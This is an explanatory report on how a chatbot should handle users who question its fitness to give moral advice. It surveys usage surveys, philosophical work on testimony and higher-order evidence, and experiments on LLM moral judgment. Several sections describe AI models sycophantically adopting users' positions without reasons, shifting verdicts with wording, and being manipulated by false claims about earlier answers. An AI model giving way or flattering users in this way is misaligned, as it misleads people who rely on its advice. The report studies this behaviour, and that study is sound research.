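# How a model should answer when its trustworthiness as a moral adviser is questioned

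## Moral advice from chatbots and the doubts users raise

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, using a large language model, a program that produces text. People use them mostly to look things up and get work done, but they also ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether a lie to a friend was forgivable, or what they owe a difficult parent. The model's stated answer to such a question is its *verdict*, as distinct from the reasons it gives and how sure it sounds. Some users then ask why a machine's opinion on right and wrong should count for anything. How the model should reply is a practical problem for the companies that train it, and partly a philosophical one.

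### Who asks

Most surveys ask about something broader than moral advice, so its prevalence has to be estimated from related questions. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) used a looser definition and found that 27% of US adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months, including people who only wanted amusement. Within that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, 31% had used it to explore how to deal with major family issues, and 26% had used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied how people rely on AI advisers. Of its 121 participants, 45% asked a chatbot about personal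 decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week and 12% never did. Most were already frequent users, with 87% using chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week.

Records of real conversations give lower figures. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of them, meaning they asked what they themselves should do. Health, career, relationships and money made up 76% of these. Ethics and spirituality shared the remainder with parenting, law and personal development, so ethics and spirituality together cannot have made up much more than 1% of all the conversations. This undercounts moral questions because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a question about what one owes a sick parent would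 probably be counted under health or relationships. Anthropic also left out requests for general opinions, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

People take personal and subjective questions to a model mainly for convenience. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 81% of participants said they do so because the model is available when they need it, 65% because it is faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% because it feels less judgmental.

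In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues found that more religious people reported seeking moral advice from AI chatbots more often, although Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle. They ran two US studies, with 348 people in March 2025 and 347 that September, and registered their predictions beforehand. Participants reported how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot, from never to once a day or more, and how often they pray and attend services. The correlations between religiosity and seeking advice were 0.31 and 0.33 (zero would mean no relation, one a perfect match), and the link remained after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics.

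Zheng and colleagues then looked for what might explain this link. People who prayed and worshipped more also sought moral advice more often from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Taken alone, this general habit statistically accounted for 81% of the link in the first study and 66% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities explained a smaller part. The researchers had thought that believing morality is objective might make it matter less who gave the advice, but this belief explained almost nothing. Surveys taken at a single moment cannot show that the habit causes the chatbot use, but the pattern suggests that many people who ask a model for moral advice also ask other sources. In Anthropic's sample, 22% mentioned having sought support elsewhere.

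People may use AI without trusting it. A YouGov survey (2026) of 1,099 US adult citizens found that 23% trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trust it not much or not at all. By comparison, 47% trust it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. In the same survey, 58% thought AI was worse than professionals at making complex ethical decisions, and 56% expected it to still be worse in ten years. Letting AI decide takes more trust than letting it advise, so these figures probably overstate distrust of its advice. Personal users are also divided over whether AI makes moral judgments about right and wrong. In the full tables of the Elon survey, by Rainie and Husser (2026), 42% agreed that it does and 28% disagreed. Agreement was 58% among the heaviest users and 18% among the lightest.

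The same person can be willing to trust AI and still doubt its advice. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 48% of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, and 83% worried that it would misinterpret scripture. But people can say they would trust AI without using it that way. When Barna asked practising Christians what they actually use AI for, questions of faith came near the bottom.

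### Where a model's moral answers come from

Users who doubt a chatbot often have some idea of how it works, and that idea is usually partly right. A language model is a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts in stages.

First, the developer trains the model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's parameters after each error. The text includes novels, court judgments, sermons, advice columns and forum arguments. A model that predicts such writing well has learned a lot about how people argue over promises, loyalty and harm, including ways of arguing that contradict one another. At this stage it has no settled outlook. It continues a text from the writer's point of view, whether the text is a Kantian's essay or a swindler's letter.

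Training on ratings narrows the range of answers a model is likely to give. The model produces several answers to the same request, people or another model judge which is better, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The model comes to produce more of whatever raters tend to favour in moral answers, such as a gentle tone, a hedge or a particular verdict. If they favour agreement, the model becomes sycophantic, which means it tends to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy or sound judgment.

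Developers also publish *behaviour rules*, documents that set out how their models should respond. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Such rules can shape a model through the ratings. To improve Claude's advice on relationships, Anthropic built artificial scenarios based on how real users push back, had Claude write two answers to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the answers followed the constitution.

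None of these training stages requires anyone to write down a verdict on a particular dilemma. When a model answers a question about a promise to a parent, it extends patterns from all of them to a case its developers may never have considered. So training explains the answer, but the model is seldom repeating something the company wrote, as a call-centre worker reading from a script would be.

### Four kinds of challenge

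Many users never raise a doubt. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes people who repeatedly asked a model whether they were doing the right thing, over ten to more than two hundred exchanges, and replied "you're right" and "I'll do it". These users showed *deference*, which means accepting a verdict because the model gave it rather than because its reasons are convincing. Other users do argue. Anthropic found pushback in 21% of conversations about relationships and an average of 15% in other domains, though much of it presumably concerned the advice itself rather than the model's trustworthiness.

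In this report, a *challenge* is a user's statement that the model is not fit to give moral advice, such as "You're a program, what would you know?" A statement like "You've forgotten that my brother offered to help" is not a challenge, because it objects only to the advice. Challenges come in four main kinds.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, followed 62 US military cadets, about 19 years old on average, through a three-month course that used a realistic command-and-control simulation. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to work with a humanoid robot and 21 to work with a human. Both advisers did the same jobs, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. At the end, every cadet faced one wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living, with about six million deaths, to the civilians dying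 and the soldiers living, with about four million. Each cadet answered three times: alone, after written advice from their adviser to minimise total deaths, and after opposite advice from the same adviser to minimise civilian deaths.

After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (48.78%) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (47.62%) shifted their answers. Of those 30 cadets, 28 shifted again after the second piece of advice. The groups are too small for the similar percentages to rule out a real difference between robot and human advisers. Some of the shifts may also come from thinking again rather than from the advice, because no group answered repeatedly without advice.

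The cadets' comments differed more than their choices. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought that the robot "is a computer program and does not know moral correctness". A third distinguished its factual competence from its moral competence: "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". One cadet with a human adviser wrote "He's an idiot", but nobody in that group questioned whether the adviser could reason morally at all.

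Nearly all these remarks are versions of the *standing challenge*, which holds that a program cannot understand right and wrong or has nothing at stake. These are separate objections: a cadet who denies that the robot knows moral correctness is raising the first, and a respondent to the Elon survey who wrote "AI doesn't care about me" was raising the second. At least one cadet who cited distrust of the robot's morals resisted its first recommendation. But the robot group as a whole changed their minds about as often as the human group, so the doubts people voice are a poor guide to how much advice sways them.

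The *origin challenge* holds that the model gives its answer only because its makers trained it to. In the online discussions collected in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), some people described using AI to think through moral decisions, while one critic objected that ChatGPT is "just assembling responses from patterns in data". The critic added that it is not a thinking entity, which is the standing challenge. People rarely separate the two challenges, but they rest on different grounds. The company has records of how it trained the model, but those records can't settle whether anything trained that way could understand a moral reason.

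Other users distrust the people behind the chatbots. Their objection, the *interest challenge*, is that a model serves its maker's commercial or political aims. Alex Suarez, a retired psychologist who talks with chatbots about art, literature and her dreams, told Newsday, "If you don't trust those guys, it's hard to trust AI." She meant Elon Musk and other technology magnates. Her worry would apply even if the models understood ethics perfectly.

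In the *track-record challenge*, the user can point to bad or inconsistent moral advice the model has given. It is the most ordinary of the four challenges, since people raise it against human advisers all the time. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites a 2023 study in which models gave inconsistent and sometimes contradictory moral advice from one prompt to the next, and the advice swayed readers more than they realised. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Kim and Ahn's *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) still lists inconsistency as a difficulty, because the same dilemma, posed twice, can bring different judgments with different reasons. The cadets' advisers reversed their recommendations within a single session, and most cadets who had followed the first recommendation also followed the second.

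### The promise about the care home

Suppose a user once promised their mother never to move her to a care home. She now has dementia, the user can no longer keep her safe at night, and they ask a chatbot whether breaking the promise would be wrong. The chatbot answers that the move is permissible because the promise was meant to protect her from neglect and abandonment, and keeping her at home now exposes her to neglect. It adds that the user can still honour the promise's purpose by choosing the care home carefully and visiting often. The user replies, "Why should I trust a machine's ethics?"

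This is a *contested moral question*, meaning that informed and reasonable people disagree about it after reflection. Some people would say that a promise binds you more strongly once the person who received it can no longer release you from it. But the user has not argued this or anything else about the promise. They have challenged the model without giving a specific reason. The phrase "a machine's" suggests that they doubt a machine's standing to give moral advice, but they could also be thinking of the model's training, the company behind it, or a bad answer it gave last week.

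The model could change four things in its next answer. It could change its verdict on the move from permissible to wrong, or lower its stated confidence from "permissible" to "probably permissible". It could add an account of itself that the first answer lacked, explaining what it is and how it came to answer as it did. It could also change the form of help, since a model can give a verdict, lay out considerations, ask questions, or refer the user to someone else. These can change independently. For example, a model can admit that it has never cared for a parent and keep the same verdict and confidence. A reply such as "You're right, I'm only a language model, and this is your decision" changes the self-description and the form of help, and also drops the verdict without giving a reason.

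Five replies are worth comparing.

| Reply | How it might go in this case | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the verdict, with reasons | "You needn't trust me. Check the reasons: what was the promise meant to protect her from?" | Nothing; the reasons come forward |
| Describing the training | "My answers come from training on human writing and on ratings of my replies." | The account of itself |
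| Stating uncertainty | "I think the move is permissible, but thoughtful people disagree about promises like this." | The stated confidence |
| Leaving the judgment to the user | "Here is what counts on each side. What was she most afraid of when she asked you?" | The form of help; the model no longer offers a verdict |
| Declining | "I shouldn't advise on this. Her doctor or your family could help." | The form of help; the model stops discussing the question |

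A single short answer could easily combine the first three. A model that declines or leaves the judgment to the user withdraws its verdict, but in the latter case it still helps with the thinking. The table has no row for announcing that the move would be wrong after all. The user has offered no reason for that conclusion, and a model that adopted it because the user seemed to want it would be *giving way*, which means adopting the user's view without being given a reason.

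## When a doubt about the adviser is a reason to change the advice

The chatbot in the care-home case gave its user a verdict and an argument about what the promise was for. The user can accept the verdict on the model's word, which philosophers call relying on *testimony*, or check whether the argument holds. "Why should I trust a machine's ethics?" is a fair question about testimony, because a user who relies on the model's word needs to know how good the model is. The question has little bearing on the argument. The user made the promise and knows what their mother was afraid of, so they can judge whether the chatbot understood the promise's purpose without knowing how good the model is.

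A doubt about the adviser can't be fully separated from a doubt about the advice. Suppose the chatbot had added that most people with dementia settle into a care home within weeks. The user would have to trust that claim or look it up, so a doubt about the chatbot extends to any premise the user can't check. It also extends to what the chatbot left out. If a night carer would make the home safe and the chatbot never mentioned one, its argument will look stronger than it is. The cadets who followed two contradictory recommendations in one session also suggest that people don't always judge the reasons they are given.

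### What the model's word is worth

Let p be the probability, in the user's mind before asking, that the move is permissible. Let r be the model's reliability, the probability that its verdict is right, and assume for now that r is the same whether the right answer is "permissible" or "wrong". The model can arrive at "permissible" in two ways. Either the move is permissible and the model got it right, which has probability rp, or the move is wrong and the model got it wrong, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − p). After hearing "permissible", the user should believe it to the degree that the correct cases make up the total:

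rp / (rp + (1 − r)(1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability on new evidence. Some values:

| Belief before (p) | Reliability (r) | Belief after "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

A user who starts at 0.3 leans against the move, but will favour it if a model that is right four times in five (r = 0.8) endorses it. A successful challenge lowers r. At r = 0.5 the model's advice is no better than chance, and the user returns to 0.3. To push them below 0.3, r would have to be under 0.5. The model would then be wrong more often than right, and anyone who knew that could beat chance by taking the opposite of its advice. "You're only a program" is no evidence that the model is that unreliable. A bare challenge can therefore remove all the weight from the model's advice,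 but it can't make "wrong" the better answer.

Users rarely know r, how often the model is right. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the model is right 80% of the time or only 50% of the time should use the average, 0.65. The formula applies only when the user is relying on the model's word. Once the user has checked the argument themselves, the model's agreement adds little evidence.

### Reliability without moral facts

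All this assumes that some verdicts are right. Some philosophers deny that there are moral facts, and even if there are, nobody has a set of known right answers to contested moral questions. The idea of reliability still makes sense if some other standard can take the place of the right answer.

One candidate is the user's considered view, meaning what they would think about the promise if they had the facts, plenty of time and the main arguments. Then r is how often the model's verdicts match the views this user would reach, so the same model might have an r of 0.9 for one person and 0.6 for another with different values. Another candidate is agreement among informed people, but they disagree about contested questions by definition. That standard can only score the model on easier questions, and people then have to guess whether the score carries over to contested ones.

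Consistency is a weaker standard, but testing it puts an upper limit on r without an answer key. Suppose a researcher gives a model each dilemma in two equivalent wordings, and the model gives opposite verdicts on 40% of the dilemmas. On any standard that ignores wording, only one verdict in each of those pairs can be right. So even if all its other verdicts are right, the model is wrong in at least 20% of its answers, and r is at most 0.8. In general, if the verdict flips on a share q of the dilemmas, r can't exceed 1 − q/2. It may be lower, since a model can also give the same wrong verdict for both wordings.

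### Beliefs explained by their causes

The origin challenge applied to people's beliefs long before chatbots existed. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between sentences true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") and sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

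A causal explanation of a belief doesn't always count against it. White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because one remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Training can likewise both explain and support a model's answer, as when the model gives that answer because its training text contained good arguments about what promises are for. But if the model answers that way because raters liked a soothing tone, the explanation gives the answer no support.

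Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) extends the worry to all of morality. Natural selection shaped what people value, favouring attitudes that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, such as care for one's children. If moral truths exist independently of those attitudes, there are two options. The first is that selection had no connection with those truths, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had discovered them. The second is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise them. Street thinks the second option is worse science than the simpler explanation that the attitudes spread because they helped people reproduce. She concludes that value depends on what people value.

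Street's argument seems to transfer to models, because raters' approval shaped a model's verdicts somewhat as reproductive success shaped human ones. But natural selection did not aim at moral truth, whereas a rater comparing two answers about a promise may well be trying to pick the morally better one. The argument also applies to the user, so it gives them no reason to prefer their own judgment to the model's.

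*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) describes a case in which an explanation of this kind should lower someone's confidence. A participant in an experiment watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and goes home convinced that it works. The experimenters then email to say that half the participants saw subliminal cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way, but they won't say which half. The participant can't reasonably argue that because pet therapy works and they believe it works, they must have been in the unprimed half. They have to set aside their opinion of the data and ask how likely it is that the opinion was distorted. If unprimed readers are right 80% of the time and primed readers 50% of the time, the participant's confidence in their conclusion should again be 0.65.

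Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the question itself. David Christensen argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that a person who receives it may have to put aside their reasons even if those reasons are good. Ronald Dworkin rejected this, holding that someone with good reasons for a belief can count the upbringing that led them to it as luck. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the news that a hypnotist had planted the belief.

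Higher-order evidence that the model is unreliable doesn't weaken the user's own ability to judge the argument. But if training skewed the model's sense of what promises are for, that skew may be why the model judges the argument sound. So the model can't answer every challenge by giving its reasons.

White and Vavova disagree about how demanding the rule should be. White argues that people must sometimes be allowed to trust their own reasoning without independent support. Requiring them to have independent grounds for thinking themselves reliable before they keep a belief would lead to general scepticism, because nobody can check all their faculties without using some of them. Vavova holds that people need to revise a belief only when they have good independent reason to think they have gone wrong, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. The choice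 matters a great deal for a language model, because training produced everything it could use to check itself. The stricter rule would require it to give up all its verdicts, and its arithmetic too, while Vavova's would let it keep them until someone produces specific evidence of error.

That evidence could come from another model. Vavova thinks Cohen should have lost confidence, because he had no independent reason to rank Oxford above Harvard and at least one group had to be mistaken. White suspects that cases like this are really about disagreement, while Vavova treats disagreement and suspect origins as two kinds of evidence of error. On either account, the disagreement between the universities is a reason for doubt. Models from rival companies can disagree too. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models the same dilemmas and found that most ranked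 them in broadly similar order, from those where they most favoured breaking a moral rule for the greater good to those where they least did. Gemini 3 Flash ranked them in a different order, which stayed the same however Huang put the question. A user who shows that another company's model reaches the opposite verdict on the promise has made a much better origin challenge than a user who says only that a company trained the model giving the advice.

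### Telling a model what it already knows

A developer might think the origin challenge can be dismissed more easily, because it gives the model no new information. The model already has the information that its makers trained it, and can describe the process when asked. Evidence one already has can't change a probability a second time. On this view, the model's answer shouldn't change when a user says "you only think that because they trained you to."

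This works if the model's confidence already reflected its training, and it might not have. Cohen had always known that he went to Oxford, but he was unsettled by the pattern among Oxford and Harvard graduates and what it suggested about his own opinion. A person can know a fact without having taken it into account, and a reminder can make them notice this. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. The worry can still be a reason to do something, such as, for a model, rechecking the argument about the promise.

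But if the reminder does show that the model was overconfident, it was overconfident before the user objected. The model should then lower its confidence in all answers of that sort, whoever is asking. If it says "permissible" to contented users and "probably permissible" to annoyed ones, its stated confidence depends on the user's mood.

Users can also give the model new information. The general fact that ratings shaped a model's answers doesn't show what shaped this one. If a user could show that raters had consistently preferred answers that reassure tired carers, the model would be in much the same position as the pet-therapy participant, except that it would also have evidence of the direction of the distortion. It should then be less sure that the move is permissible. Someone who has just learned how ratings work may reasonably trust the model's advice less, even if the information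 isn't new to the model. The model can agree that this is reasonable without changing its own estimate.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

Some of the best evidence against models as moral advisers concerns the way people phrase their questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than the people in the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, the models usually favoured doing nothing,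 and more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias.

In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues posed the same choices in logically equivalent wordings. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse the advice. People showed no such bias. Both of the models' biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. To find the source, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version tuned as a chatbot but neither in the version that had only learned to predict text. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it gives grounds for replacing the vague complaint that a company trained the model with a specific one, that a particular stage of training probably introduced an error.

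The user in the care-home case asked whether breaking the promise would be *wrong*, so "no" was the permissive answer. A model biased towards "no" could have given that answer because of the bias alone, and might also have said "no" if the user had asked whether breaking the promise was permissible. Omission bias would instead favour leaving the mother where she is.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers shifted even when only the labels on the options changed, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Answers can also vary when the question stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports an experiment that gave GPT-4o the trolley problem 1,000 times, asking whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from several people onto one. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever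 41.5% of the time, advised against it 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. Whichever answer is right, at most about 57% of its clear answers can have been correct. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, was much more consistent and advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time, though that advice could still be wrong.

These are old models, but Huang tested ten more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 established dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. A yes/no question combines three things that could sway the answer: the words "yes" and "no", the order of the options, and whether the verdict affirms what the question proposes. Huang varied these independently in 23 model configurations, which mostly differed in the amount of reasoning. In every configuration, at least one of the three affected the answers.

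The effects differed from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off did worst on an ordinary yes/no test. It scored −0.91, where −1 means answering "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" on every dilemma. Some of its planned data are missing, but nearly all of the measured effect came from the answer words and their order. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it leaned clearly towards affirming whatever the question proposed, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. It tended to approve when asked about approving and to oppose when asked about opposing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) had found a general lean towards "no" in an earlier generation of models. Because the bias varies between models, users can't correct for it with a simple rule, such as distrusting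 every "no". More reasoning often shrank the effects, and Opus 5 had only small ones with maximum reasoning, but in other models it mainly changed the mix of effects.

Two other findings of Huang's limit how far a challenger can rely on this. The effects were largest where a model was close to undecided and vanished where it had a settled view. And when models answered in their own words, without answer options, they committed to a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. Those decisions agreed well with the same models' numerical ratings of the two courses of action (median correlation 0.87). Most people who ask a chatbot about a promise get prose back, so their experience is probably closer to this than to the yes/no tests. But Huang never altered the stories themselves, and a user who retells a dilemma will usually change some details.

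A user can test a verdict by asking the reverse question in a new conversation, where the model can't simply match its earlier answer. If "Would it be permissible?" and "Would it be wrong?" lead to the same verdict, the complaint about wording is much weaker in this case. If they lead to opposite verdicts, the model had no settled view, and it should say that it can't give a verdict.

### Doubts that begin with the verdict

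Some users may question the adviser because they dislike the advice. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with a total of 804 people. Participants read stories in which an AI system did the same statistical job of flagging an unusual pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, the AI found that a loan manager had rejected same-sex couples unusually often, a finding that fits liberal moral intuitions. In another, it found that a judge had sided unusually often with claims against polluting companies, which fits conservative intuitions.

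In all three studies, people's willingness to act on the AI's finding depended partly on whether it fitted their own views, even after the researchers controlled for general attitudes to AI. Agreement affected trust less consistently. The effect was clear in the second study but not the first, and in the third it appeared for stories about LGBTQ+ rights but not the environment. Trust depended at least as much on general attitudes to AI as on agreement. Liu and Moore had expected conservatives to show the stronger effect, but liberals did in the first two studies, though this comparison is weak because most participants leaned left.

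The AI in these stories only detected patterns and offered no moral argument, and nobody could challenge it. It is a guess, though a reasonable one, that in conversation people who distrust an unwelcome verdict would ask, "Why should I trust a machine?"

Trusting an adviser less because it disagrees with you isn't always bias, as Liu and Moore point out. Suppose a user thinks there is only a 10% chance that moving their mother is permissible, and that the model is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or guessing at random. A good model would answer "permissible" in 26% of such cases (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and a guessing model would do so in half of them. On hearing "permissible", the user should therefore lower the chance that the model is good from 50% to about 34%, and raise the chance that the move is permissible from 10% to about 17%. So a sensible person can lose trust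 in the model and still move a little towards its view. If this user then challenges the model, the doubt comes from a strong prior opinion about the promise, and the model could help by asking what that opinion is based on.

### What each challenge warrants

A challenge that applies to all of a model's moral advice, such as the claim that it doesn't understand anything, should usually change neither its verdict nor its confidence. Reliability concerns how often the verdicts are right, and a chess program can find good moves whether or not it understands chess. The comparison is imperfect because contested moral questions, unlike chess games, have no agreed result to check the answers against. Understanding might therefore be the best clue to whether a model that does well on familiar dilemmas will do well on strange ones. That is a reason for modest confidence about strange dilemmas, but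 it already applied before the user raised the challenge. If the user objects that the model has nothing at stake, it also has nothing to gain from its answer. Whether people should defer even to a reliable moral adviser is a separate dispute. By contrast, a user who says that the model has never met their mother is pointing to missing information, which can reasonably lower its confidence.

The objection that a model's advice may serve its maker's interests is stronger for some questions than for others. An AI company has no obvious stake in a verdict on a care home, but it has a good deal to gain when a user asks whether it's all right to spend every evening with the chatbot instead of with friends. Suppose the model answers "that's fine" 90% of the time when it is fine and 60% of the time when it isn't. If the user starts out thinking the two are equally likely, "that's fine" raises the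 probability that it is fine only to 60%, while "that isn't fine" raises the probability that it isn't to 80%. In such a case the model should express less confidence in an answer that suits its maker, and the user can give more weight to one that doesn't.

How much a challenge to the model's track record should change its advice depends on the user's evidence. A single bad answer on a comparable question should change little. If the model had answered 16 out of 20 such questions correctly by the user's own standards, one more mistake lowers r from 0.80 to 0.76, and the user who began at 0.3 ends at 0.58 instead of 0.63. Evidence that the model gives opposite answers to the same dilemma the user is asking about is far more serious, because there may then be no verdict to defend.

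An origin challenge that gives no detail is no reason for the model to change its advice or its confidence. If the challenge includes detail, such as a known slant in the ratings or a rival model's opposite verdict, the model should lower its confidence and recheck its argument. If its confidence falls to about 50%, it should stop saying "permissible" and say that it doesn't know. To move from there to "wrong", it would need a reason that bears on the promise. The user might add, for instance, that their mother knew about the danger at night when she asked for the promise, and wanted to stay at home anyway. That would undercut the chatbot's claim that the promise was about neglect, however good or bad the chatbot is as an adviser.

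## Whether current models keep their moral judgments under challenge

A model should keep its verdict when the care-home user says only "You're a machine" or "I still think it's wrong", and reconsider when they add that their mother knew about the danger at night. Testing only one of these can mislead, because a model that never changes its verdict passes every test of bare pressure, and one that always agrees passes every test of openness to correction. A better measure is how often a model changes its verdict when given a good reason, minus how often it does so when given no reason. A model that changes its verdict for 70% of good reasons and 10% of bare objections scores 60 points, while a model that always changes its verdict and a model that never does both score zero.

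No published study of moral advice seems to report that difference, but several measure parts of it. In the most detailed, *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas on topics such as scarce resources, punishment, privacy and everyday conflicts. One, close to the care-home case, was whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B).

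Before a language model produces a word or digit, it assigns a probability to each candidate. Wang and Koch measured the probabilities of the digits 1 to 7 before and after introducing some influence. These probabilities aren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they asked it 20 times and counted the answers. The method can detect a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. If the probability of "5" falls from 90% to 55%, the model still answers 5, but a little more pressure might change its answer.

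### Opinions without reasons

In one of their three studies, Wang and Koch gave a model a position it had not favoured, with no argument for it. They presented the position as the model's own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's, and in a separate condition they only told the model to consider it. The table shows how often the model then assigned a higher probability to that position than to its original answer.

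| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's answer | Another AI's answer | "Consider position X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

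Wang and Koch class the top three models in the table as older and the other five as newer. The older models adopted 80% to 100% of the positions described as their own earlier answers, and the newer ones adopted 12% to 42%. The results for positions attributed to users come closest to measuring whether a model gives way when challenged, and there the newer models switched in 11% to 18% of trials.

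Even that may overstate how much they defer to users. On 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch tried a line that didn't say whose answer it was: "An earlier response to this question was: X." Three of the newer models adopted X in 5% to 23% of trials with this line, and in 8% to 17% when the line attributed X to the user. For these models, much of the effect may come from seeing an answer, whoever gave it.

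The last column is less reassuring, because the newer models' answers moved far more when they were told to consider a position than when they were told that the user held it. They may have taken "consider position X when answering" as an instruction to answer X, which would be a misreading rather than a change in moral judgment. But users do talk this way, and someone who writes "consider that it might be wrong" wants the model to think about the possibility rather than simply reply "it is wrong".

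A model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers has a different effect in a real conversation, where its first verdict is already part of the text. There, the tendency should usually help the model keep that verdict, good or bad. Anthropic uses the same tendency to make its tests harder. It gives a new Claude model part of a real conversation in which an older version behaved sycophantically, and the new model treats the older one's replies as its own. Users can also easily exploit the tendency by falsely claiming that the model said the opposite yesterday.

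A short sentence can also sway a model's choice between two options. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models from five families the same choices with and without a cue, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group or the other. They tested cues favoring each option to see whether a model resists one side more than the other. The cues shifted choices by an average of 15 percentage points when models decided which group of people to rescue, 18 points on questions involving social stereotypes, and 12 on everyday dilemmas. Repeating the questions without a cue shifted choices by only 1 to 2.5 points.

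Letting the models reason before answering cut the effect of social pressure, including the user's stated preference, by about 65% on the rescue choices but only slightly on the stereotype questions. Reasoning also more than tripled the effect of showing the model three sample answers that favoured one group. In their written reasoning, the models discounted the user's preference on principle but treated the examples as clues to what the task required, which may explain the difference.

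### Arguments for near and distant views

Most users who disagree offer an argument. In another study, Wang and Koch reminded each model of its original answer, then gave it a persuasive argument for a specific position one to six steps away, on the other side of the scale. In six of the eight models, the average answer moved 31% to 50% of the way towards a position one or two steps away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four steps away. Qwen-2.5's average answer moved about 40% of the way in both cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2's moved a larger share of the way towards distant positions than near ones.

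Wang and Koch compare this with a finding that people tend to accept views within a certain range of their own and reject those beyond it. But some of the pattern is arithmetic, because an argument that always moves the answer by one step closes half of a two-step gap and a fifth of a five-step gap. Qwen-3.7-Max moved about one step whether the view was near or far. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved less in response to distant views, but the drop was only from about 0.8 of a step to 0.6.

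The models seldom adopted the distant position itself. When the argument was for a position four steps away, the probability of Claude Sonnet 4.5's original answer fell by about 35 percentage points, and almost none of that went to the position argued for. That can be a sensible response to a single argument. A chatbot that judged the move to the care home clearly permissible, and was then given a good argument that it was seriously wrong, might reasonably change its answer to "probably permissible".

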